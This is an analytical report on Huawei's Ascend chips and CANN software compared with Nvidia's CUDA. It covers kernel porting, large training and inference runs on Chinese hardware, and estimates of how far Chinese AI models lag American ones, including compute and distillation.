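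A large laboratory that moves its code off Nvidia loses more from the delay than from the engineers' salaries. Engineers who spend six months moving code cannot spend that time improving the next model, while a rival that stays on Nvidia avoids the delay. Laboratories that train on Nvidia and run their models on Ascend also have to maintain two versions of their software, so they have more code to adapt each time they add a new kind of operation.

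AI coding tools, like developers, are better prepared to write kernels for Nvidia's chips than for Ascend. The Shenzhen engineers note that recent language models learned from a large stock of public CUDA code, while Ascend has an uncommon design and its own programming languages. The engineers built an AI agent called AuraKernel that compiles, tests and times each version of a kernel on a real chip and saves the techniques that work. *AscendCraft* (2026) instead has a language model write the kernel in a simplified language, which a second step translates into AscendC.

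If these tools work well, they could greatly reduce the work of switching from Nvidia. They might help Huawei more than Nvidia, whose users already have most of the kernels they need. But the tools can also make CUDA kernels faster.

No published survey seems to separate Chinese developers' opinion of CANN from their inexperience with it. Huawei claims 4 million Ascend developers and more than 3,000 software partners, according to GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026). The count does not show how many developers write kernels or train large models, which are the skills in short supply.

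According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, practitioners interviewed at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai repeatedly described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind, and one called them "less than H100". They also said that adapting software to Chinese chips took engineering work. The first complaint is about hardware, so it would remain even if every developer in China knew how to use Huawei's CANN software.

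### Many Chinese platforms

A developer who leaves CUDA also has to choose among several Chinese alternatives. Huawei has CANN, and Cambricon has NeuWare, described in Machine Heart's *Cambricon Achieves Day‑0 Native Support for DeepSeek‑V4, Uniting Two Chinese AI Leaders*. Baidu, Alibaba and smaller companies such as Biren, Enflame and Moore Threads also design chips. A kernel tuned for one of these chips usually has to be rewritten for another.

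Each platform therefore has fewer users to find faults and less sales revenue to pay for fixing them. According to IDC, Chinese makers other than Huawei and Alibaba together shipped about 570,000 AI cards in China in 2025. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million there, all of which use CUDA.

Huawei's range of AI chips is fragmented too. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) found many variants of the Ascend 950 with different core counts, memory capacities and cache sizes. They think some exist only for testing or in simulation. Huawei pairs weaker logic dies with weaker memory so that it can sell parts that fall short of the full specification.

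This helps Huawei get more use out of its scarce components, but it makes tuning harder. Shan and Patel tested a variant with 56 vector cores by splitting a simple memory-reading task into different numbers of pieces. The delay was 182 nanoseconds with 56 pieces and 391 with 64, probably because the last eight had to wait for free cores. On a variant with 64 cores, 64 pieces might be best.

In 2025 Huawei, Biren, Enflame, Moore Threads and others formed the Model-Chip Ecosystem Innovation Alliance to agree on common standards. Tom's Hardware judged that the chips differ too much to share low-level software, but that common model formats and programming interfaces were realistic. A developer could then write a model once in PyTorch and run it on any member's chip. The model might still run slowly, because a shared interface does not provide fast kernels for each chip.

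Fragmentation is less of a problem for companies that only want to run a popular model, because others adapt the model to different chips for them. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence used its FlagOS system to adapt the smaller DeepSeek model, V4-Flash, to a range of Chinese chips. Cambricon adapted both V4 models through vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, and published its code. A laboratory that invents a new kind of attention has to write the kernel itself, because no one else has needed it before.

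### Opening CANN to outsiders

Huawei at first expected developers to adopt its own tools. It offered MindSpore as an alternative to PyTorch, with a translation layer for models from other frameworks. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend AI chip ecosystem scales up* says MindSpore still lacks wide support outside China. CANN was largely closed. Developers could use finished packages but could not see or repair most of the underlying code, so anyone who found a bug had to report it to Huawei and wait.

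In August 2025 Huawei announced that it would make CANN fully open source, according to China Daily's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025). Tech-Now's *Huawei’s Open-Source AI Push at Huawei Connect 2025* describes the more limited plan announced the next month, in which Huawei would publish only the compiler's interfaces but fully open the rest of CANN by the end of the year. Outsiders can therefore connect a new language to the compiler but may not be able to repair the compiler itself.

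Huawei now also contributes code to the open-source projects that developers already use, including PyTorch, Triton, vLLM and verl, a library for reinforcement learning. This makes habit matter much less for people who never write kernels. They know PyTorch better than CUDA, and they can keep most of their code if CANN supports the operators they need. The much smaller group of engineers who write kernels has to learn how the Ascend works.

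### What DeepSeek ported for V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models, gives mixed evidence on whether software keeps laboratories on Nvidia. DeepSeek tested one major new component on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, so the chips running it constantly send tokens to one another. The component divides the experts into small groups so that a chip can calculate with one group while it receives tokens for the next. This made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general, and up to 1.96 times as fast when delay mattered most. The report gives these figures for both platforms together, so it is unclear from them which platform gained more.

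DeepSeek published only the CUDA version of this component at the time. It wrote most of its other new kernels in TileLang, a language in which programmers describe how to divide up the data and leave many details to a compiler. Without these kernels, PyTorch would have split the model into hundreds of small operators. DeepSeek's engineers were moving to a language that could work on other chips, but they still judged correctness against CUDA, making sure that TileLang kernels could match the results of handwritten CUDA kernels bit for bit.

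On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released support for Huawei's Ascend chips in TileLang and in five collections of kernels, which cover matrix multiplication, attention, communication between experts and other operations. It also developed a system of 128 Ascend 950s with Huawei, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). DeepSeek said that TileLang offers "a simpler programming model" than CUDA.

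TileLang could weaken CUDA's hold more than any improvement to CANN could, because engineers who write in it can use most of their skills on different chips. They cannot yet reuse all their code, and DeepSeek keeps separate Ascend versions of two of its libraries, DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication and DeepEP for communication.

Other developers can now use these kernels without repeating DeepSeek's work. The first laboratory to leave CUDA has to do the most work, and each one that publishes its code reduces the work for the next.

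### Learning by forced use

Nvidia's software improved partly because leading laboratories tested its limits and reported what failed. Huawei long lacked such customers. Developers avoided CANN, Huawei's equivalent software, because it was immature, and the lack of users kept it that way.

Epoch AI thinks export controls could break this circle. Laboratories short of Nvidia chips have to run more work on Ascends and tune their programs closely to them, and what they learn can help Huawei improve both its chips and CANN. Chinese laboratories may also share more with Huawei than closed American companies would with a supplier, since many already publish their models.

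The V4 report includes an example of such feedback. DeepSeek tells chip designers that each gigabyte a second of link speed can support about 6.1 trillion operations a second in its expert layers, and that faster links bring little benefit. By that rule, an Ascend 950DT running at 1,000 trillion operations a second needs about 163 gigabytes a second. Huawei gives it about six times that. The extra speed may not be wasted, because other kinds of communication need more, but Huawei could use such advice to decide how to allocate silicon and power.

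Results in 2026 suggest that the process has begun. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only CUDA ran them properly on the first day. Shan and colleagues found that both CUDA and CANN ran V4 properly on its first day. TrendForce said that several Chinese chips supported V4 without delay, whereas non-Nvidia chips used to lag by months. The two accounts may differ because "support" can mean anything from producing correct text to producing it fast enough to sell.

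Huawei also had a head start. DeepSeek gave Chinese chipmakers, but not American ones, early access to V4 for tuning, according to AI Proem's *Part 2*. Huawei engineers presented their adaptation in a livestream a few hours after the release, Chow and Chen reported, so they must have done most of the work beforehand. Yet the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang ran V4 on Nvidia chips from the first day, mostly without major problems.

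The experience of Nvidia's rival AMD shows how much software matters and how quickly it can improve. On the day V4 came out, AMD's MI355X generated one or two of the model's tokens a second for each user, slower than people read. Less than a month later, AMD's engineers had made it more than 100 times as fast, mainly by replacing slow PyTorch routines with proper kernels. Export controls didn't hold AMD back, so its poor start shows how hard it is for any company to support a new model outside CUDA.

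Nvidia's software is also improving. Shan and colleagues found that the same Nvidia B200 chips ran V4 at about 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt in April and nearly 500,000 in early June. Huawei would have had to make CANN about 1.7 times as fast in six weeks just to keep the relative gap the same.

The effect of forcing developers to use Huawei's chips also depends on which work they must do on them. According to Asia Society, the laboratories that train China's best models do so largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips in foreign data centres. Beijing also allows H200 imports only for training. Huawei therefore gets plenty of experience with inference but much less with frontier training, which is where R2 failed. The US rule of November 2026 that restricts renting chips abroad may push more training onto Ascends, which could speed up CANN's development.

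### Barrier or delay?

Analysts disagree about how mature CANN is. In September 2026 Epoch AI called it "years behind CUDA". A month later, Shan and Patel called Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expected DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027.

Each judgement could be right about different users. DeepSeek has excellent kernel engineers, close help from Huawei and a planned installation large enough to justify the effort. A smaller company with an unusual model has none of these. Shan and Patel had also tested a 950 themselves, while Epoch's main example of failure was R2, which used the older chips.

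Developers' habits alone seem more likely to delay a switch from Nvidia than to prevent it permanently. Learning CANN gets easier as others publish kernels, and large laboratories can manage it even now. Small teams could stay with Nvidia for many years because they gain little from switching. Their choices matter more for Huawei's reputation and its pool of trained engineers than for whether a Chinese laboratory can train a leading model.

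The quality of Ascend's software could remain a problem for longer. Every new model design needs new kernels, and Nvidia will usually have more people writing them. But if Chinese laboratories design their models for Ascend first, Nvidia's users will sometimes have to wait for kernels that run on their chips.

The clearest test would be which chips a large laboratory chose if it could use any. Chinese officials made companies that wanted H200s explain why, and those explanations would show how often the reason was speed, software or the effort of moving code, but nobody has published them. If Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong and laboratories moved inference back to Nvidia, that would suggest they had used Ascends only because they had to. If they still kept new work on Ascends, developers' habits would have begun to favour Huawei.

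Two other signs are easier for outsiders to see. One is how long a new model takes to run fast on Ascend when Huawei has had no early access to it. The other is the speed difference between a standard recipe and an expertly tuned one, which was almost threefold in the Shenzhen port. If CANN matures, ordinary teams should come much closer to the experts' speed without help. AsiaOne reports that Huawei expects its systems to be widely used for training in 2027, so both signs should become easier to judge within a year.

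## What has been trained and run on Chinese chips

After DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Ascend chips in 2025, it was unclear whether anyone could train a very large model on them. Several developers have since done so, on clusters of up to about 50,000 chips. Nearly all the evidence comes from the developers, who have published more about how fast the chips ran than about what the training cost.

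Companies use the word "training" loosely. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns general patterns from trillions of tokens. In post-training, the developer teaches the model narrower skills, often by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good answers.

### Huawei's Pangu Ultra

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a paper by Huawei's own researchers, describes an early large run that trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips, apparently 910Bs. An earlier cluster of 4,000 chips ran at 18.9% of its theoretical maximum speed and processed 610,000 tokens a second. The larger cluster reached 30% and 1.46 million tokens a second. Throughput rose 2.4-fold because the larger cluster had about 1.5 times as many chips and each chip did about 1.6 times as much work.

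The researchers split the exchange of data between chips into two steps. Tokens first crossed the slow links between servers, then reached the right expert over the fast links inside each server, while the chips kept calculating. To save memory, the chips recalculated some intermediate results when needed and temporarily moved others to the server's main memory. The researchers also predicted which experts would be busiest and spread them across the chips.

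They also chose the model's shape to suit the hardware. Trying thousands of designs on a real cluster would have cost far too much, so they simulated about 10,000. In the simulation, a 61-layer model trained nearly 15% faster than a 66-layer model with otherwise identical settings. The simulator predicted that a full pass of the final model would take 15.5 seconds, somewhat less than the actual 17.2 seconds.

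Huawei says the model performs about as well as DeepSeek's R1. But a cluster of 6,000 chips is small. At 1.46 million tokens a second, it would take nine months to process the 35 trillion tokens that Meituan used for its model a year later.

### Meituan's LongCat 2.0

Meituan, best known for food delivery, released LongCat 2.0 on 30 June 2026. According to Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, the company claimed it was the first Chinese model with more than a trillion parameters to be trained entirely on domestic hardware. Meituan's model page, *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token, and more than 35 trillion tokens of pre-training. Meituan's launch post, quoted by Nugraha (2026) in *LongCat 2.0*, gives the number of chips as "over 50K".

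A common rule of thumb for training compute is six operations per active parameter per token:

operations = 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵

If the chips were Ascend 910Bs, each could do about 376 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Suppose they obtained 30% of that speed while running, and made progress 60% of the time. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the run would take:

chip-days = 10²⁵ ÷ (376 trillion × 0.30 × 0.60 × 86,400) ≈ 1.7 million

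Spread over 50,000 chips, that is about 34 days. Cunningham reached almost the same result. Only three of the numbers come from Meituan:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 48 billion on average, from 33 to 56 billion | Disclosed by Meituan |
| Pre-training data | More than 35 trillion tokens | Disclosed by Meituan |
| Number of chips | More than 50,000 | Disclosed by Meituan |
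| Operations per active parameter per token | 6 | Rule of thumb, which leaves out attention and some other work |
| Speed of each chip | 376 trillion operations a second | Assumes the Ascend 910B |
| Utilisation | 30% | Cunningham's assumption, taken from Pangu Ultra |
| Productive time | 60% | Within Cunningham's range of 40% to 75% |

Over the whole of Cunningham's range for productive time, the run would take between 28 and 52 days.

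Meituan reported that its cluster reached a steady rate of more than a trillion tokens a day (杨, 2026, *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*). At a trillion a day, 35 trillion tokens would take 35 days, and each chip would process about 230 tokens a second, close to the 243 of Pangu Ultra. The two models differ, but the similarity makes Meituan's figure easier to believe.

The same rate implies that the chips did useful work at about 18% of a 910B's theoretical speed, equivalent to 30% utilisation for 60% of the time. But "steady" may mean that the rate excludes interruptions. If so, the chips reached only 18% even while running, and the whole run took longer than 35 days. Meituan also mentions "millions of accelerator-days", and two million would mean 40 days on 50,000 chips.

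### Which chips Meituan used

Meituan did not name its chip supplier but, as Shen points out, it said that it used HCCL, Huawei's communication library. It also said that its chips had much less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham concludes that they were probably Huawei's 910Bs, which have 64 gigabytes, or similar chips from another Chinese company. The 910C and the 950 have too much memory to fit the description.

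Meituan may instead have used Huawei's 910C. It describes superpods of up to 48 machines. With eight chips in each machine, the largest would have 384 chips, as many as Huawei's CloudMatrix, which uses 910Cs. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, or 64 for each of its two logic dies. If Meituan counted each die as a separate device, its 50,000 devices would be 25,000 910Cs. The total computing power would be almost the same, so the estimate of 34 days would still hold.

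### What Meituan's run proves

Meituan says it completed pre-training without a rollback, meaning it never had to return to an earlier saved copy because the model had gone wrong. That would be a great improvement on DeepSeek's experience with R2. Meituan wrote kernels that give exactly the same result every time, so engineers can tell a faulty chip from ordinary rounding differences, and it automated recovery from failures. 杨 reports that the daily failure rate fell by more than 70% and utilisation rose 1.5-fold, but these numbers are hard to use without the starting values. Meituan had published no technical paper by August, according to Nugraha, and nobody outside the company can confirm its account.

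If the account is accurate, Chinese chips can complete a very large pre-training run, though probably not as cheaply or quickly as Nvidia's. At their rated speeds, 50,000 910Bs do as much arithmetic as about 20,000 H100s, roughly 2% of what the largest American data centres can hold.

A laboratory also trains many smaller models to test its ideas before the final run, which Cunningham thinks may take a fifth or less of the total compute. If the final run took a fifth, LongCat would have needed about 8.6 million chip-days in all, or nearly six months on the whole cluster. Meituan says it used its specialised chips for the full training run and for serving the model, but this does not establish whether it also used them for the earlier experiments.

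The resulting model is good but not among the best. In Meituan's own table, LongCat scores 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, against 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. According to Cunningham, its results in independent tests are closer to those of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models. The Chinese chips are not the direct cause. As long as they calculate correctly, the same training on Nvidia chips should produce much the same model, with fewer chips or in less time.

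### Ascend's part in DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek's V4 is a stronger model than LongCat, but there is no good evidence that DeepSeek pre-trained it on Chinese chips. Cunningham notes that Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training, but that Huawei's announcement of support for V4 did not specify a stage. Shen writes that V4-Pro, the larger version, used Chinese chips only for inference. The two reports are compatible if Reuters meant post-training and Shen meant that DeepSeek did not use Ascends for pre-training.

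In July 2026, a leaked transcript circulated online of a private session in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours. In it, Liang says that DeepSeek had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei Ascend chips. Bloomberg then reported that DeepSeek had paused a funding round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. This suggests that the session took place, but it doesn't confirm every number in the transcript.

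Cunningham estimates that sixteen thousand chips could have handled inference for 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day running only V4-Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion running mostly the smaller V4-Flash. Demand for DeepSeek's models, excluding its free chat service, was perhaps 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The same chips could also have done much of the post-training, because most of the time in modern reinforcement learning goes to generating answers, which is the same work as inference.

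Outsiders have shown that Ascends can also handle the more demanding kind of post-training, which updates all of V4-Pro's parameters. *SLAI T-Rex*, by a Shenzhen team, describes raising utilisation from 11.7% to 34.2% on a cluster of about 1,000 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware. The training also raised V4-Pro's average score on planning and resource-allocation problems from 70% to 77%.

The team's measurements give some support to Huawei's belief in large, tightly connected systems. Before the improvements, sending tokens between experts took only 7.6% of the total time, which the team credits to the CloudMatrix's fast links. Combining partial results from different chips took 25%, and passing data from one group of layers to the next took 19%. Even with fast links, the engineers had to reorganise the work to reduce the time spent on these last two steps.

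### Serving users from Ascends

Ascend chips have their best record in inference. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published a version of DeepInfer, the program it uses to serve its models, that runs on both Nvidia's chips and the Ascend 950. According to the state-owned Global Times, DeepSeek says it already serves V4.1-Flash to large numbers of users on Ascend 950DTs (Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*).

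DeepSeek also published its revenue from the chips. With an average input of 98,000 tokens, each card brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. A card cost about 250,000 yuan in September, so a fully occupied one would recover its price in 88 days. Electricity, the rest of the server and idle hours would lengthen that considerably, but even several times 88 days would be short for such an investment. However, the revenue depends on what DeepSeek charges, and the figure does not show whether an Nvidia chip would earn more.

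Good results on Ascend chips can require redesigning the model. According to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), MiniMax, whose M4 model runs unusually fast on the Ascend 950DT, changed its attention method so that only about 0.2% of the data enters the calculation. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said the company had increased M4's efficiency 55-fold in two months. But he gave the model only 50 points out of 100 and said limited computing power was the biggest constraint in building it.

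### Do four Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip?

In the leaked transcript, Liang equates DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips with about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham tested this four-to-one ratio against the GB300 and found that it depends on the work:

| What is compared | Huawei chips needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and speed | About 2 |
| Arithmetic in the same number format | About 5 |
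| Inference in practice | 3 to 5 |
| Large-scale training in practice | 8 to 10 |

Liang's ratio is therefore reasonable for inference but much too favourable to Huawei for training. The inference range fits the few measurements available. In a public benchmark, a rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. Cunningham's estimate for V4-Pro comes to 190 to 300 million tokens a day per Ascend after allowing for downtime and uneven demand, so one GB300 would equal four to six Ascends. Without that allowance, it would equal 2.5. The comparison is rough because the Nvidia test used shorter prompts and well-tuned software, while the Ascend figures come from a model of the hardware.

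Training is harder for Huawei than inference because one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others waiting for its data. An inference operator can run many separate copies of a model, so a fault stops only one. For the 950DT, a fivefold gap in arithmetic becomes an eight- to tenfold gap in training if Huawei's clusters lose 1.6 to 2 times as much of their capacity to waiting, failures and restarts. This loss is the least certain part of the estimate because no one has published results from the same large training run on both companies' chips.

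A 910B is about half as fast as a 910C, so by Cunningham's ratio one GB300 would do the training work of 16 to 20 910Bs. At that rate, about 3,000 GB300s, or some 40 racks, could have trained LongCat as quickly as Meituan's 50,000 chips.

Whether this makes Huawei expensive depends on what the buyer would pay for Nvidia. At $37,000 for a 950DT and Epoch AI's assumed $40,000 for a B300, a buyer would have to spend seven to nine times as much on Huawei chips for the same amount of training. But a Chinese company cannot buy a B300 at that price. If the Blackwell servers on offer in mainland China for more than 20 million yuan hold eight chips, each chip costs about 2.5 million yuan, ten times as much as a 950DT. At that price, Huawei's chips would cost about the same as Nvidia's for the same amount of training and no more than half as much for inference, so a Chinese laboratory can have good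 reasons to buy Ascends even though an American one has none.

Cunningham estimates that Huawei's newer 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300. The older 910C uses about three times as much.

### Newer training runs

China Telecom has since pre-trained a large model on Ascends too. In November 2026 its Xingchen AGI Lab published *TeleChat to Xing4*, which describes pre-training a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. The cluster's rated computing power is about a third of that of Meituan's cluster. The lab used Huawei's MindSpore instead of PyTorch, so it relied on Chinese software as well as Chinese chips.

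Like Huawei's researchers, the laboratory found that Ascends do best with fewer, wider layers. Each layer adds work that the 910C is bad at, such as choosing experts and moving data. A design with 45 wide layers trained about 10% faster than one of similar size with 60 narrower layers.

The laboratory also tried to keep the chips from sitting idle. In one test with very long texts on 1,024 chips, it spread the model's parameters across the chips in each SuperPoD instead of dividing the layers into successive stages, which raised throughput by about 14.5%. It also reserved some cores of each server's main processor for sending work to the chips, because other programs had been causing delays.

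China Telecom is training a model with a trillion parameters and has released a smaller version with 29 billion, which it trained entirely on Ascend chips. Other laboratories are trying the same with smaller projects. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) lists five models trained on Chinese chips by June and reports that more laboratories are moving the earlier phases of training onto those chips.

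The most important case could be DeepSeek's next model, V5. In November 2026 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported, citing several industry sources, that DeepSeek plans to train it on Ascends (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The available chips might be enough. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model on the scale of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model of 2026, in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on how well the cluster ran. The same number of GB300s would take about five days.

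Setting aside 50,000 of the 160,000 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install would take almost a third of them away from customers. They would be unavailable for much longer than the final training run, because the experiments before it need chips too. If DeepSeek does train V5 this way and publishes how many chips it used and for how long, outsiders will be able to see how much harder training became for one of China's best laboratories after it switched from Nvidia.

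## Whether less compute leaves Chinese models behind

Chinese laboratories have a small fraction of their American rivals' computing power, but most estimates put their best models three to eight months behind in 2026. By comparison, Epoch AI puts Huawei's chips around four years behind Nvidia's. The gap in models may be smaller because Chinese laboratories get more out of each chip, learn from the answers of American models, or use more Nvidia chips than outsiders can see. Washington can restrict access to American models and chips, but it cannot prevent Chinese laboratories from using their own hardware efficiently.

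### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A Chinese model's lag is the time since an American model first reached the same score. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025, scored 145. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April that year, scored 147, so Moonshot was just under seven months behind. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

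Epoch's newer figure compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a fair substitute for comparing Chinese and American models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months since January 2026 and an average gap of 8 points. But according to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. American models seem to have improved unusually fast in early 2026, so a four-month lag then meant a larger difference in ability than it would have a year earlier.

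The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, based on which models solved which tasks. On the resulting scale, a model 400 points stronger than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model solves half the tasks of a given difficulty, which is odds of one to one, the stronger would solve ten out of 11. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it has some stake in the results.

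Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3, came out on 16 July 2026 and made the gap look smaller. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that scores models on a set of nine tests, ranked it third with 57 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute even wrote that China had caught up in frontier AI, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

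K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by the US centre and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, but the best American models did so in 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results from them.

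| Estimate by | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the frontier, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
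| Zvi Mowshowitz | Kimi K3, July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Interconnects | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Perhaps 3 to 5 months |

The last two rows are commentators' judgements. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks the model probably does better on benchmarks than in practice. The newsletter Interconnects called K3 "a true frontier model". Both countries have released newer models since July, so the lag in December may be different.

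Some observers express the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, the lowest on record, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. When scores are high, a small percentage gap can mean a large difference in failure rates. A model that scores 94 out of 100 is about 3% behind one that scores 97, but it fails twice as often.

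### What the compute gap alone would predict

Epoch AI has also estimated how much computing went into training some of these models. The table gives it in trillions of trillions of operations:

| Model | Released | Training compute | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI, US) | February 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (China) | August 2025 | 3.6 | 138.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, US) | August 2025 | 4.9 | 139.6 |
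| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, US) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, US) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |

OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute for GPT-5 as Moonshot used for K2 Thinking. By McGuire's figures, frontier training compute grows 4.2-fold a year. If compute were all that mattered, the lag would be:

lag in years = ln(16) ÷ ln(4.2) ≈ 1.9

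Moonshot should therefore have been almost two years behind, but it was seven months behind. A seven-month lag corresponds to only about 2.3 times less compute, so something other than compute made up for the remaining factor of about seven. The estimate is rough, because it relies on figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 that Epoch calls speculative.

A model's performance clearly depends on more than compute. DeepSeek matched Grok 3 six months later with about a hundredth of the compute, and OpenAI beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of Grok 4's. OpenAI's small gpt-oss model was almost as efficient as DeepSeek's, so Chinese laboratories are not the only ones that can train models with little compute.

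### Kimi K3 and efficiency

At the World Economic Forum in 2026, Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said, "We knew we didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026). That constraint pushed the company towards basic research and efficiency.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes three main ways in which its design saves work:

- The model contains 896 experts and sends each token through only 16 of them. About 104 billion parameters are active at a time, so a token takes roughly a 27th of the arithmetic it would take if the model used all of them.
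- In ordinary attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention keeps a compact running summary instead.
- A layer normally receives the outputs of all earlier layers added together. In K3, a layer can pick out the earlier outputs that are most useful to it.

Moonshot says these changes, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. That presumably means K3's methods need about 40% as much compute to reach the same quality.

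But Moonshot also used more compute. It trained K2, which had 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). At six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 3 trillion trillion operations. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it needs 3.25 times as much arithmetic per token. Training it on the same number of tokens would take about 10 trillion trillion operations, and training it on 35 trillion tokens, the number Meituan used for LongCat 2.0, would take about 22 trillion trillion. Extra compute therefore probably contributed more to K3 than the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency did.

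The efficiency gain would also not have been enough to keep up. Moonshot took about a year to get from K2 to K3. If its compute had stayed flat, a 2.5-fold gain would have offset less than eight months of growth at the American frontier. American laboratories were also finding better methods that year, and they can study Moonshot's methods more easily than Moonshot can study theirs, because Moonshot published a technical report and released K3's parameters. Efficiency therefore narrows the gap only where Chinese laboratories improve it faster than American ones do.

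K3 is also expensive to use. According to Fortune, it costs $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Artificial Analysis found that a typical task costs $0.94 with K3 and $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol. K3, the Chinese model closest to the frontier, therefore has only a small price advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two American models ahead of it.

### Distillation

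In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can replace some of the most compute-intensive trial and error in post-training. Suppose a model solves a hard programming task once in 100 attempts. It would need about 100 attempts to produce one correct solution to train on, whereas a stronger model might supply a good solution on the first try.

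American companies and officials say Chinese laboratories are secretly distilling American models on a large scale. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. Kratsios said Moonshot ran an internal platform for distillation and switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Moonshot denies the accusation, though it did not respond to requests for comment at the time.

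Distillation cannot have supplied most of what these models know. Even if each of the 13 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, which is generous, they would total 130 billion tokens, less than 1% of the text that Moonshot used to pre-train K2. Moonshot also had at most about six weeks to use answers from Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, before releasing K3 on 16 July. That is enough time to improve post-training, but K3's pre-training must have been largely finished when Fable came out. Moonshot could have used older American models for longer.

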